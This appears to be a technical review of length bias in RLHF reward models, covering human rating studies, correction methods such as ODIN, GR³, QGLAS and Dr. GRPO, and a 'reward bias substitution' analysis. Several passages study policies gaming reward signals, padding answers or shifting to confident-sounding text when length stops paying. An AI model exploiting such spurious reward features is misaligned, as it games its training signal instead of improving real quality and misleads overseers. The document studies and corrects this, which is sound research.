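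Reward models also respond to wording in ways that have little to do with content. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also gave systematically higher or lower rewards to text that resembled the style of particular language models. A simple correction worked less well on this sensitivity to style than on length bias.

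### Typical wording in human preferences

Human labels could carry a similar bias into a reward model, even if no language model takes part in the judging. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. This preference is called typicality bias, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly would reproduce it.

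A simple formula shows what this could do to a policy. Suppose the annotators' score is the quality of a response, $q$, plus $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the reference model. The best policy under the usual goal of preference training, with drift penalty $\beta$, then becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without typicality bias, two equally good replies keep their original odds. With the bias, if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and a reply that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes four times as likely. The policy therefore becomes more conventional even though the conventional replies are no better. In effect, a reward based purely on human judgment includes a generation-based reward.

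Two responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality. The more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of the preference for it is justified.

### What people's ratings reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) analyzes how people rate responses. It uses data from PRISM, in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses by 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Each participant saw up to four responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could compare responses to one prompt rated by one person. They also controlled for which model wrote each response.

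| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association. It was still the strongest when participants compared two samples from the same model later in a conversation, but the association was only a third as large, at 1.84 points.

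Participants may have had good reason to prefer longer responses, because the median response had only 57 words, and at that length more text often means more information. The coding program found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed responses and 7% asked for shorter ones, though it missed many indirect requests. Those who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, and the study didn't check whether they were. The study also didn't vary length while keeping the content fixed, so the ratings can't be used to separate an honest preference for detail from a bias toward length.

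The coherence result gives little evidence about predictability, because the measure counts defects, namely cut-off endings, invented turns of dialogue and heavy repetition. A reward based on probability would favour the repetition that people marked down.

### What a verdict removes and what it keeps

Judging removes the effects of adding up token probabilities. A long proof doesn't drive the reward to zero, and an unusual synonym lowers the reward only if the judge marks it down, which fits the results of Razin and colleagues with paraphrases.

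Basing a reward on judged quality can't remove effects that come from the preference labels. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs as DPO learns from the same imbalance in length. The predictability of the text also still affects the reward through language-model judges, and perhaps through human labels, but it is one influence among several, whereas a plain log-probability reward measures only predictability.

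Developers have to measure length bias separately for each judge and each set of criteria, because no formula gives it, as one does for the length bias of a log-probability. The bias may change sign when they switch to a newer reward model.

The harm from the bias depends on what varies within a group. In AlignXplore, a judge that always picked the longer of the two stored replies would give every description in a group the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from that group. If the policy wrote the responses itself, it would learn from the same judge to write longer ones. Correction methods aim to remove that pressure without discarding useful detail.

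## Methods for removing length from quality rewards

Length and quality can go together for two reasons. Length may merely accompany quality, as when careful writers check their facts and also tend to write a lot. Or it may carry quality, because a fuller answer needs more words. With arrows pointing from causes to effects, the two cases are

$$\text{length} \leftarrow \text{writer's care} \rightarrow \text{quality}$$

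$$\text{length} \rightarrow \text{room for needed detail} \rightarrow \text{quality}$$

Length sometimes contributes to quality, because shortening an answer would remove needed detail. Sometimes it only accompanies quality, and an editor could shorten the answer without making it worse. In either case, length can also affect the score directly, regardless of quality, and this direct effect is the length confound. A good correction removes the direct effect and leaves the other causal relationships unchanged.

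Suppose someone asks how to move a website to a new server, which takes five steps. Three answers explain one, three and five steps in 40, 120 and 200 words, and an accurate reward gives them 1, 3 and 5 points. These scores correlate perfectly with length. Removing the correlation means subtracting one point per 40 words, which gives all three answers a score of 0. A fourth answer also explains one step in 40 words, but it is slightly better worded and originally scored 1.2. It now scores 0.2, higher than the complete answer.

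A biased reward and an unbiased one could produce exactly the same lengths and scores, so every method below has to assume something about how quality relates to length.

### Estimating how scores rise with length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty for every token or character. Regression methods instead use data to estimate the part of a score that length predicts, and subtract it.

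Dubois and colleagues took this approach in 2024 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, which evaluates finished models. A judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and a logistic regression then predicts the verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta\ell / s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh limits the effect of very large length differences. After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities over all instructions. If $\theta$ is 0.4 and the length term adds 0.4 on an instruction of average difficulty, where $\gamma_x$ is 0, the predicted win rate is 69% with the real lengths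 and 60% at equal length.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared win rates with and without length control. When five models were instructed to be concise or verbose, their win rates varied by 27.9% on a normalised scale without length control and by 11.0% with it. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98 on one version of that ranking and from 0.94 to 0.95 on a later one. But the regression requires knowing which model wrote each answer and which instruction it belongs to, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a training reward.

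Huang and colleagues' own method needs only a pool of responses that a reward model has already scored. They split each score into a calibrated reward and a bias that depends on length alone:

$$r(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

In its basic form, the method averages the scores of all responses of similar length, treats that average as the bias, and subtracts it. A small pool with invented scores is enough to do this by hand:

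| Length in words | Score | Average at similar length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 100 (answer A) | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| 110 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 290 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 300 (answer B) | 3.3 | 3.2 | +0.1 |
| 310 | 3.3 | 3.2 | +0.1 |

If A and B answer the same prompt, B leads by 0.7 before calibration and A leads by 0.5 afterwards. This reversal is justified only if long and short answers are equally good on average. If the 300-word answers in this pool really deserve 0.8 more than the 100-word ones, only 0.4 of the 1.2-point difference is bias, and B should still lead by 0.3. Huang and colleagues offer a constant for subtracting only part of the estimated bias. The correct value here would be one third, but nobody could work that out from the scores.

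The full version replaces the average with locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a line through the nearby points, giving more weight to close points and less to outliers, and uses the line's value at that length as the bias. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, while a fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. Applying a fixed penalty and then the local regression raised accuracy on RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses, by an average of 3.11 points. No model lost more than about one point.

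They also used calibrated scores to choose pairs for DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average answer length in characters:

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Raw scores | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9 / 1,967 | 41.8 / 2,404 | 50.0 / 1,989 | 51.4 / 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9 / 1,967 | 41.0 / 2,438 | 48.4 / 1,996 | 50.5 / 1,858 |
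| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0 / 1,521 | 62.8 / 2,365 | 67.5 / 1,491 | 69.5 / 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0 / 1,521 | 63.2 / 2,106 | 66.3 / 1,426 | 70.5 / 1,780 |

The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character achieved 42% to 85% of the improvement that local regression did. Reward models score on different scales, so a 
penalty that suits one may not suit another. When Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank language models, the same penalty barely changed the rankings from one reward model and worsened those from another.

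A fixed penalty per token also requires the bias to grow linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH dialogues rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. If the bias added 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of 0.02 points per token would correct a comparison between 50-token and 100-token answers, but it would wrongly lower a 300-token answer's score by 2 points relative to a 200-token answer's.

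Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Then they train a small network that sees only a response's length and produces a value $\hat{r}$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. In the last stage, they continue training the reward model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat{r})|$$

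where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up with the changing reward model.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the preferred response was longer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where it was shorter. Overall accuracy changed little, from 70.1% to 69.8%. The drop on pairs with a longer preferred response doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at judging quality, because always picking the longer response would score 100% on those pairs. After DPO with labels from the corrected reward model, answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and the length-controlled win rate against the supervised model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

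Zhao and colleagues describe the method of Huang and colleagues as linear, but it fits a series of local lines, which can also follow a curve. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their own method with this calibration, which takes less compute, so their results support fitting a curve over a straight line but don't show that their method is better than the calibration. They also acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

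### Two heads, one of them discarded

Preference data reward length, and a reward model has to put that information somewhere. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give it a place of its own. Their reward model has two output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. One head gives a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Leaving out the weights of the terms, the loss for a preference pair is

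$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L) + |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell) + |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's and $\ell$ is length in tokens. The logarithm trains the sum of the two heads to predict the labels. The correlation terms push the quality score to be unrelated to length and the length score to follow it closely. The final term keeps the heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, at right angles, so that they use different features of the response. During reinforcement learning, the developers discard the length head and use only $r_Q$.

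On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people, the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. It fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when the preferred response was longer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when it was shorter, so much of the gap between the two cases remained. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length preferred those from policies trained with the quality head.

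The training objective demands no correlation with length on any kind of prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this goes too far for questions such as "Explain to me like I'm five", where people want a longer explanation. They keep the length head and let a third head decide from the prompt how much it should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

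They compared this adaptive method, ALBM, with an ordinary reward model, ODIN and training on length-balanced data. All used WebGPT and Vicuna 7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
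| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The error rates are weaker evidence of overcorrection than they look. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the preferred or rejected response was longer, and a longer response can win even when the question doesn't need a long answer. Any correction will make more errors on pairs where the longer response won. The drop in overall accuracy is more worrying, though it could also mean that the labels favour length.

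Results after reinforcement learning show the same pattern. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, and on length-sensitive prompts it won 26% and lost 40%. ALBM's policy won 37% and lost 28% overall. ALBM's answers averaged 228 tokens and ODIN's 206, so a bias toward length in GPT-4o might help explain why ALBM did better than ODIN. That bias would not explain why ALBM beat the ordinary policy, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. The prompt weight $w(x)$ is learned from the same labels as the rest of the model, so if annotators like padding in answers to a certain kind of question, the model will learn to reward it there.

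### Comparing two prompts for one response

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, also object to forcing a separation between quality and length, because a user may ask for a particular length. They first replaced every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt" and found that reward models still chose the preferred response about 60% of the time, roughly as often as with the real prompts. The preferred response was the longer one in 59.8% of the pairs.

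Their response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model keeps the response fixed and compares prompts. Suppose the preferred response to "Explain photosynthesis" has 150 words. It should score lower if the prompt also sets a limit of 100 words, because it then breaks an instruction. A rejected response should score higher under a prompt whose length limit it meets. With $x^{-}$ for a prompt whose limit the response breaks and $x^{+}$ for one whose limit it meets, the added loss is

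$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x^{-},y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(x^{+},y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training combines these comparisons with the ordinary preference pairs, which roughly doubles the data.

Cai and colleagues tested judgment separately from length by having GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the preferred response longer and once with it shorter. Across six starting models, ordinary reward models scored between 54.3% and 60.8%, ODIN between 56.1% and 67.6%, and the response-conditioned models between 69.6% and 73.1%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 policy with PPO against reward models of the same size. Responses averaged 671 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 343 with ODIN and 308 with the response-conditioned model, which also led to the highest judged quality.

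It isn't obvious why this works, because the new comparisons never directly teach the model that length is neutral. Each has the same response on both sides, so any part of the score that depends only on the response cancels out, including a general preference for long text. Cai and colleagues think that learning to read explicit length limits turns a hidden bias into something the model understands. Their ablation shows that both kinds of comparison are necessary, since with only one kind, accuracy fell back to about the level of an ordinary reward model. Models trained with only the $x^{-}$ comparisons gave lower scores whenever a prompt mentioned a limit, even if the response met it.

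### Counterfactual pairs

Another way to separate length from content is to vary one while holding the other fixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, start from a diagram in which the prompt affects both the content and the length of a response, content and length affect each other, and the reward model scores only the finished response. Ordinary preference data doesn't show what score a response would have received at another length, so they generate the missing examples.

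GPT-4o-mini produced two kinds of variant from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response was preferred. Content-fixed variants keep the meaning and change the length, for example by adding or removing filler. Length-fixed variants keep roughly the same length and change the content, for example by replacing facts or removing details. A classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

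Suppose response A beat the shorter response B. The program makes a version A′ with A's content at B's length and has a reference reward model compare A′ with B. The preference has flipped if the model prefers B. A pair counts as length-biased if more than half the tests flip its preference, and 47% of pairs met this threshold. The program adds the flipped comparisons to the training data, with B labelled as better than A′. It also adds comparisons between A and a variant of A that has the same length but worse content, to train the model to judge content when length is equal.

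The flipped labels depend on the strong assumptions that rewriting preserves everything useful in A and that the reference model judges content correctly once the lengths match. If shortening A removed a helpful example, the new label trains the reward model to treat the original A's content as worse. The new label also replaces the original preference with the judgment of a model that has just shown a length bias.

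The results are mixed. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which removes the bias but is no better than guessing. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also about chance. Yet a policy trained against it with PPO improved its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 19.0% to 37.2%, with answers 45% shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain this, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote similarly short answers and had a win rate of only 12.2%. It is unclear how training against a reward model that barely beats guessing improved the policy so much, and Kim and colleagues don't explain it.

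### Rescaling rewards within a group

Developers can also correct the reward model's scores during reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. One way is to subtract a fixed penalty for each token, but the policy can then score higher by stopping early with a wrong answer than by working through to a correct one. For example, if correct answers get 1, wrong answers get 0, and the penalty is 0.001 per token, a correct 1,200-token answer scores −0.2 and a wrong 100-token answer scores −0.1.

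Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), changes the reward $r_i$ of each response in a group to

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is its length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A wrong answer with reward 0 stays at 0 however short it is. Comparing each response with its own group gives hard prompts a larger length budget than easy ones. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because dividing a negative reward by a larger number would raise it. For chat, Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response from the reward model's score and pass the difference through the logistic function. They do this to make training more stable, but it also keeps every reward positive.

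The table gives scores followed by average length in tokens. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and the Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 66.6 / 1,139 | 40.1 / 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 / 2,374 | 33.9 / 1,993 |
| GR³ | 85.9 / 1,377 | 44.1 / 859 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 77.2 / 1,171 | 50.2 / 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 / 2,343 | 53.5 / 1,670 |
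| GR³ | 92.8 / 1,178 | 55.8 / 765 |

The 8B model scored higher on Arena-Hard-Auto when trained with GR³ than with plain GRPO, and its answers were half as long. If the judge favours long answers, the comparison understates GR³'s advantage. The method also worked on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 initially scored 39.4% on the 2025 AIME competition. Training with GR³ raised this to 46.9%, with 8,582 tokens per answer, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%, with 12,540 tokens.

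Li and colleagues choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a response with the group's highest reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This protects a good response of average length but not a long one. If every response in a group has the highest reward, the longer ones necessarily get negative advantages, so the training program drops such groups. For mathematics, they used $\alpha = 0.33$. With $\alpha = 1$, answers became much shorter but accuracy improved less.

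### Letting quality decide the direction

When rewards are graded instead of right or wrong, rescaling can turn a better response into a negative example. Take two responses with rewards of 0.70 and 0.80 and lengths of 200 and 600 tokens. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rescaled rewards are

$$\frac{0.70}{1 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.61 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.80}{1 + 0.3 \times 1.5} = 0.55$$

The policy now moves away from the response with the higher reward.

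In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026), Weng, Bi and colleagues measured how often this happens by applying GR³ with $\alpha = 0.3$ to stored groups of responses. The advantage changed sign in 5.1% of cases with a learned reward model, 11.5% with a language-model judge and 18.6% with a rubric. When they converted the same rewards to right-or-wrong values, the average rate was only 0.3%.

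Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), first computes advantages $A_i$ from quality alone and then adds a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{c}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - \ell_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\, 0,\, c\right) \text{ if } A_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the average length of the responses with positive advantages, and $c$ is the relative shortening at which the bonus stops growing. Only responses of above-average quality can get the bonus, and it never lowers an advantage, so every advantage keeps its sign. The strength $\lambda$ is larger when the good responses are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

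Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.80, 0.78, 0.50 and 0.40, and the two good ones have 600 and 300 tokens. Their advantages are +0.18 and +0.16, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is 450. With $c = 0.5$ and the strength settings from the main experiment, the shorter one's advantage rises by 0.13 to +0.29, so it now receives more reinforcement than the longer one. The two poor responses keep their advantages of −0.12 and −0.22, even if one of them is very short.

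Weng and colleagues tuned each method to shorten responses by about a third compared with training on quality alone. On Qwen3 4B, QGLAS kept 102% of the average quality gain from quality-only training, and GR³ kept 75.5%. On the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 98.4% and 70.2%. For Qwen, QGLAS improved creative writing but did slightly worse than quality-only training on instruction following and difficult prompts.

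Sign reversals explain part of the difference. Setting every reversed advantage in GR³ to zero raised its retained share of the quality gain from 75.5% to 86.8%. A version of QGLAS with a constant $\lambda$ never reverses a sign but retained only 82.0%, so adjusting the strength to each group also matters.

The comparison may not reflect GR³ as its developers use it for chat. Li and colleagues list a chat coefficient of 0.00133, less than 1/200 of the 0.3 that Weng and colleagues used. With that value, the rewards in the example above would stay at about 0.70 and 0.80, so the better response would still score higher. One possible reason such a small coefficient had any effect is that Li and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn a tiny difference into a large advantage. Weng and colleagues turned off that division. The printed value could also be a mistake.

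QGLAS doesn't correct a biased reward model. If the reward model scores a padded answer above the group average and a concise one below it, QGLAS preserves both signs, and the concise answer gets no bonus. QGLAS limits how much length a policy adds while optimizing for quality, but it still relies on the reward model to measure quality.

### When the update rule makes responses longer

Responses can also grow when the reward has no length bias. GRPO in its original form divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, and Liu and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this favours long wrong answers over short ones. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer then gets a weight of −0.005 and each token of the long one −0.001, so the policy learns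 to avoid the long answer's tokens only a fifth as strongly. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, responses can therefore grow steadily.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO, replaces the response's length with a constant $L$ and stops dividing by the standard deviation. Without the clipping that both algorithms use, the contributions of response $i$ are

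$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{1}{\ell_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_{i,t}) \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad \frac{1}{L}\,\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r)\big) \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_{i,t})$$

Each token's weight now depends on the answer's reward, not its length. Liu and colleagues report that this made wrong answers shorter without reducing accuracy. The change is unrelated to length normalization of log-probabilities in a reward, although both involve dividing by the number of tokens.

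Dr. GRPO can't stop a policy from exploiting a reward model that gives long text higher scores. The GRPO objective as written by Li and colleagues already omits the division by length that Dr. GRPO removes, yet chat responses doubled in length under it. If their code matches the formula, something else must have caused the growth, most likely the reward model.

### What each method needs and assumes

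Some of these methods work at different stages, so developers can combine them, for example by calibrating a reward model and then training with Dr. GRPO. Combining two methods that both subtract a length term from the reward risks correcting the same bias twice. After a length correction, the policy may still exploit another feature, such as formatting.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | How it can overcorrect |
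|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Verdicts on shared instructions, with each answer's author known | Any direct effect of length on the verdict is bias | It underrates models whose longer answers are more complete |
| Post-hoc calibration | A pool of scored responses | Average quality is the same at every length | It removes credit for useful detail |
| Non-linear fitting (FiMi-RM) | Preference pairs and further training of the reward model | Whatever follows the fitted curve is bias | It removes credit for useful detail |
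| Two heads (ODIN) | Preference pairs and a new reward model | Quality doesn't correlate with length | It underrates long answers to questions that need them |
| Prompt-dependent weight (ALBM) | The same as ODIN | Labels show which prompts need length | It may discount detail where labels give length too little weight |
| Response-conditioned model | Added prompts with length limits, about twice the data | Learning to follow length limits weakens the bias | With one kind of comparison missing, any limit can lower the score |
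| Counterfactual pairs | A language model to rewrite responses and a check on meaning | Rewriting changes length without changing content | Detail lost in shortening counts against the original content |
| GR³ | Groups of responses with non-negative rewards | Brevity should count more when the reward is higher | A large coefficient makes good long responses negative examples |
| QGLAS | Groups of responses | The reward ranks quality correctly | It favours the shorter of two good responses, even if the reward missed something in the longer one |
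| Dr. GRPO | A change to the update formula | The growth comes from the update, not the reward | It applies no length penalty, so the risk is low |

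## How to test whether a correction has worked

Developers usually test a length correction on a fixed set of responses, checking that the reward no longer correlates with length and still ranks good responses above bad ones. But training changes the policy until it writes responses unlike those in the set, and the corrected reward may behave differently on them. For example, a policy that can no longer gain reward through length may gain it through another feature, such as a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution*, named after this kind of failure, analyses the difference between how a corrected reward behaves on the fixed set and how it behaves on the trained policy's responses.

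### Removing one feature from a reward

Call the fixed set the audit set, and let $\Phi$ be a list of measurable features of a response, such as its length and how confident it sounds. The linear reliance of a reward $\tilde{R}$ on these features is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi \tilde{R}]$$

with averages over the audit set. These are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression of the reward on the features. The coefficient for length describes how the reward changes with length when the other features stay the same. The correction, called a projection, subtracts that part:

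$$\tilde{R}'(x,y) = \tilde{R}(x,y) - g_{\text{length}}\, \phi_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

On the audit set, the corrected reward has a length coefficient of exactly zero, and the other coefficients are unchanged. A test for linear reliance on length in that set will therefore always pass.

Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Users care only about accuracy. If the features are uncorrelated in the audit set, each has a coefficient of 1, and the corrected reward is confidence plus accuracy.

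What this does to the policy depends on how the features go together in the reference model's own responses. Suppose its longer responses hedge more, so that length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, and are slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3. With normally distributed features and a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy has these averages, relative to the reference model:

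| | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

The reward for length had kept confidence down, because longer responses hedged more. When that reward is removed, confidence doubles and accuracy falls. The overall reward's coefficient for confidence stays at 1 throughout, so the audit set does not show the change.

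### The possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing two policies, one trained with the correction and one without. It asks whether true quality changed, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it tells us nothing about quality once the other features are known. With the same reward as above, different correlations in the reference model produce every outcome:

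| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

A contaminated success improves quality but also shifts another spurious feature. Substitution includes cases where another feature shifts and quality stays the same.

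The definition of substitution counts any shift, even a decrease. In the paper's proof, length and the second feature have a correlation of +0.5, so the policy labelled as a substitution exploits the second feature less after the correction than before. It is odd to call a decrease substitution. The proof works equally well with the negative correlations in the table, which make confidence rise.

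### Why the audit set can't separate these outcomes

The table contains most of the impossibility proof. Its five rows differ only in the reference model. They share the same audit set, the same uncorrected and corrected rewards, and the same true quality for each audit response. Any score computed from the audit set is therefore the same in every row, including ranking accuracy, correlation with length, and even a comparison with true quality.

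The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for a given drift penalty and that the audit responses don't follow the reference model's distribution. It also assumes bounded rewards and features that don't duplicate each other. It shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Still, the paper cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy.

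Developers can partly get around this result if the audit responses come from the reference model and they know $\beta$. They can then estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each response by $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta}$, normalised for each prompt. With $\beta = 0.5$, though, a response whose reward is 3 points higher gets about 400 times the weight, so the estimate can depend mostly on a handful of responses.

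To test whether a correction has worked, it is enough to measure true quality and every other spurious feature on responses from both trained policies. This is true almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. However, it is hard to know which features to measure and to find a trustworthy measure of quality. A test that finds no shift in confidence or sycophancy can still miss a shift in a feature that nobody measured, and comparing averages can miss a change that makes some responses overconfident and others too timid.

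The scale of the reward also affects the comparison. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. In the worked example, removing length cuts the reward's standard deviation on the audit set from 1.73 to 1.41. Rescaling the corrected reward to its original standard deviation would raise average accuracy from 1.00 to 1.22, undoing most of the loss, but it would also raise confidence to 1.22.

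The choice of audit set also matters. If reward rises with length along a curve, the estimated slope depends on which lengths the set contains. In one of the paper's simulations, the estimated length coefficient was −1.40 on a set of unusually short responses and +1.00 on a set of average length. Subtracting the length effect estimated from the short set improved true quality, but subtracting the one estimated from the average set reduced it.

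### Shorter answers that are more confident and less accurate

The researchers then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps with GRPO and a current reward model from the Skywork series. From each reward they subtracted $\lambda/100$ per token, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four seeds at each setting. The table shows how the averages moved as the penalty rose:

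| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions, free-form answers) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |

Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same after training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. By the paper's definition, this is a harmful substitution.

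However, the label doesn't establish the mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The policy may have lost accuracy because shorter answers left less room to recall and check facts, which would be closer to overcorrection. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of how much the reward model favoured length, so it could easily have been too strong. The researchers cite earlier evidence that reward models score hedging poorly, which makes their explanation plausible, but they didn't test whether accuracy still fell when confidence was held fixed.

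A length correction might also affect sycophancy. Eight models wrote 14,375 open-ended responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the post's author to be at fault. Responses that sided with the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy gave in to the user.

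### Testing published corrections again

The researchers also re-tested the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues on five reward models. When they pooled all AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newest reward models all favoured shorter responses after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five favoured longer responses after calibration.

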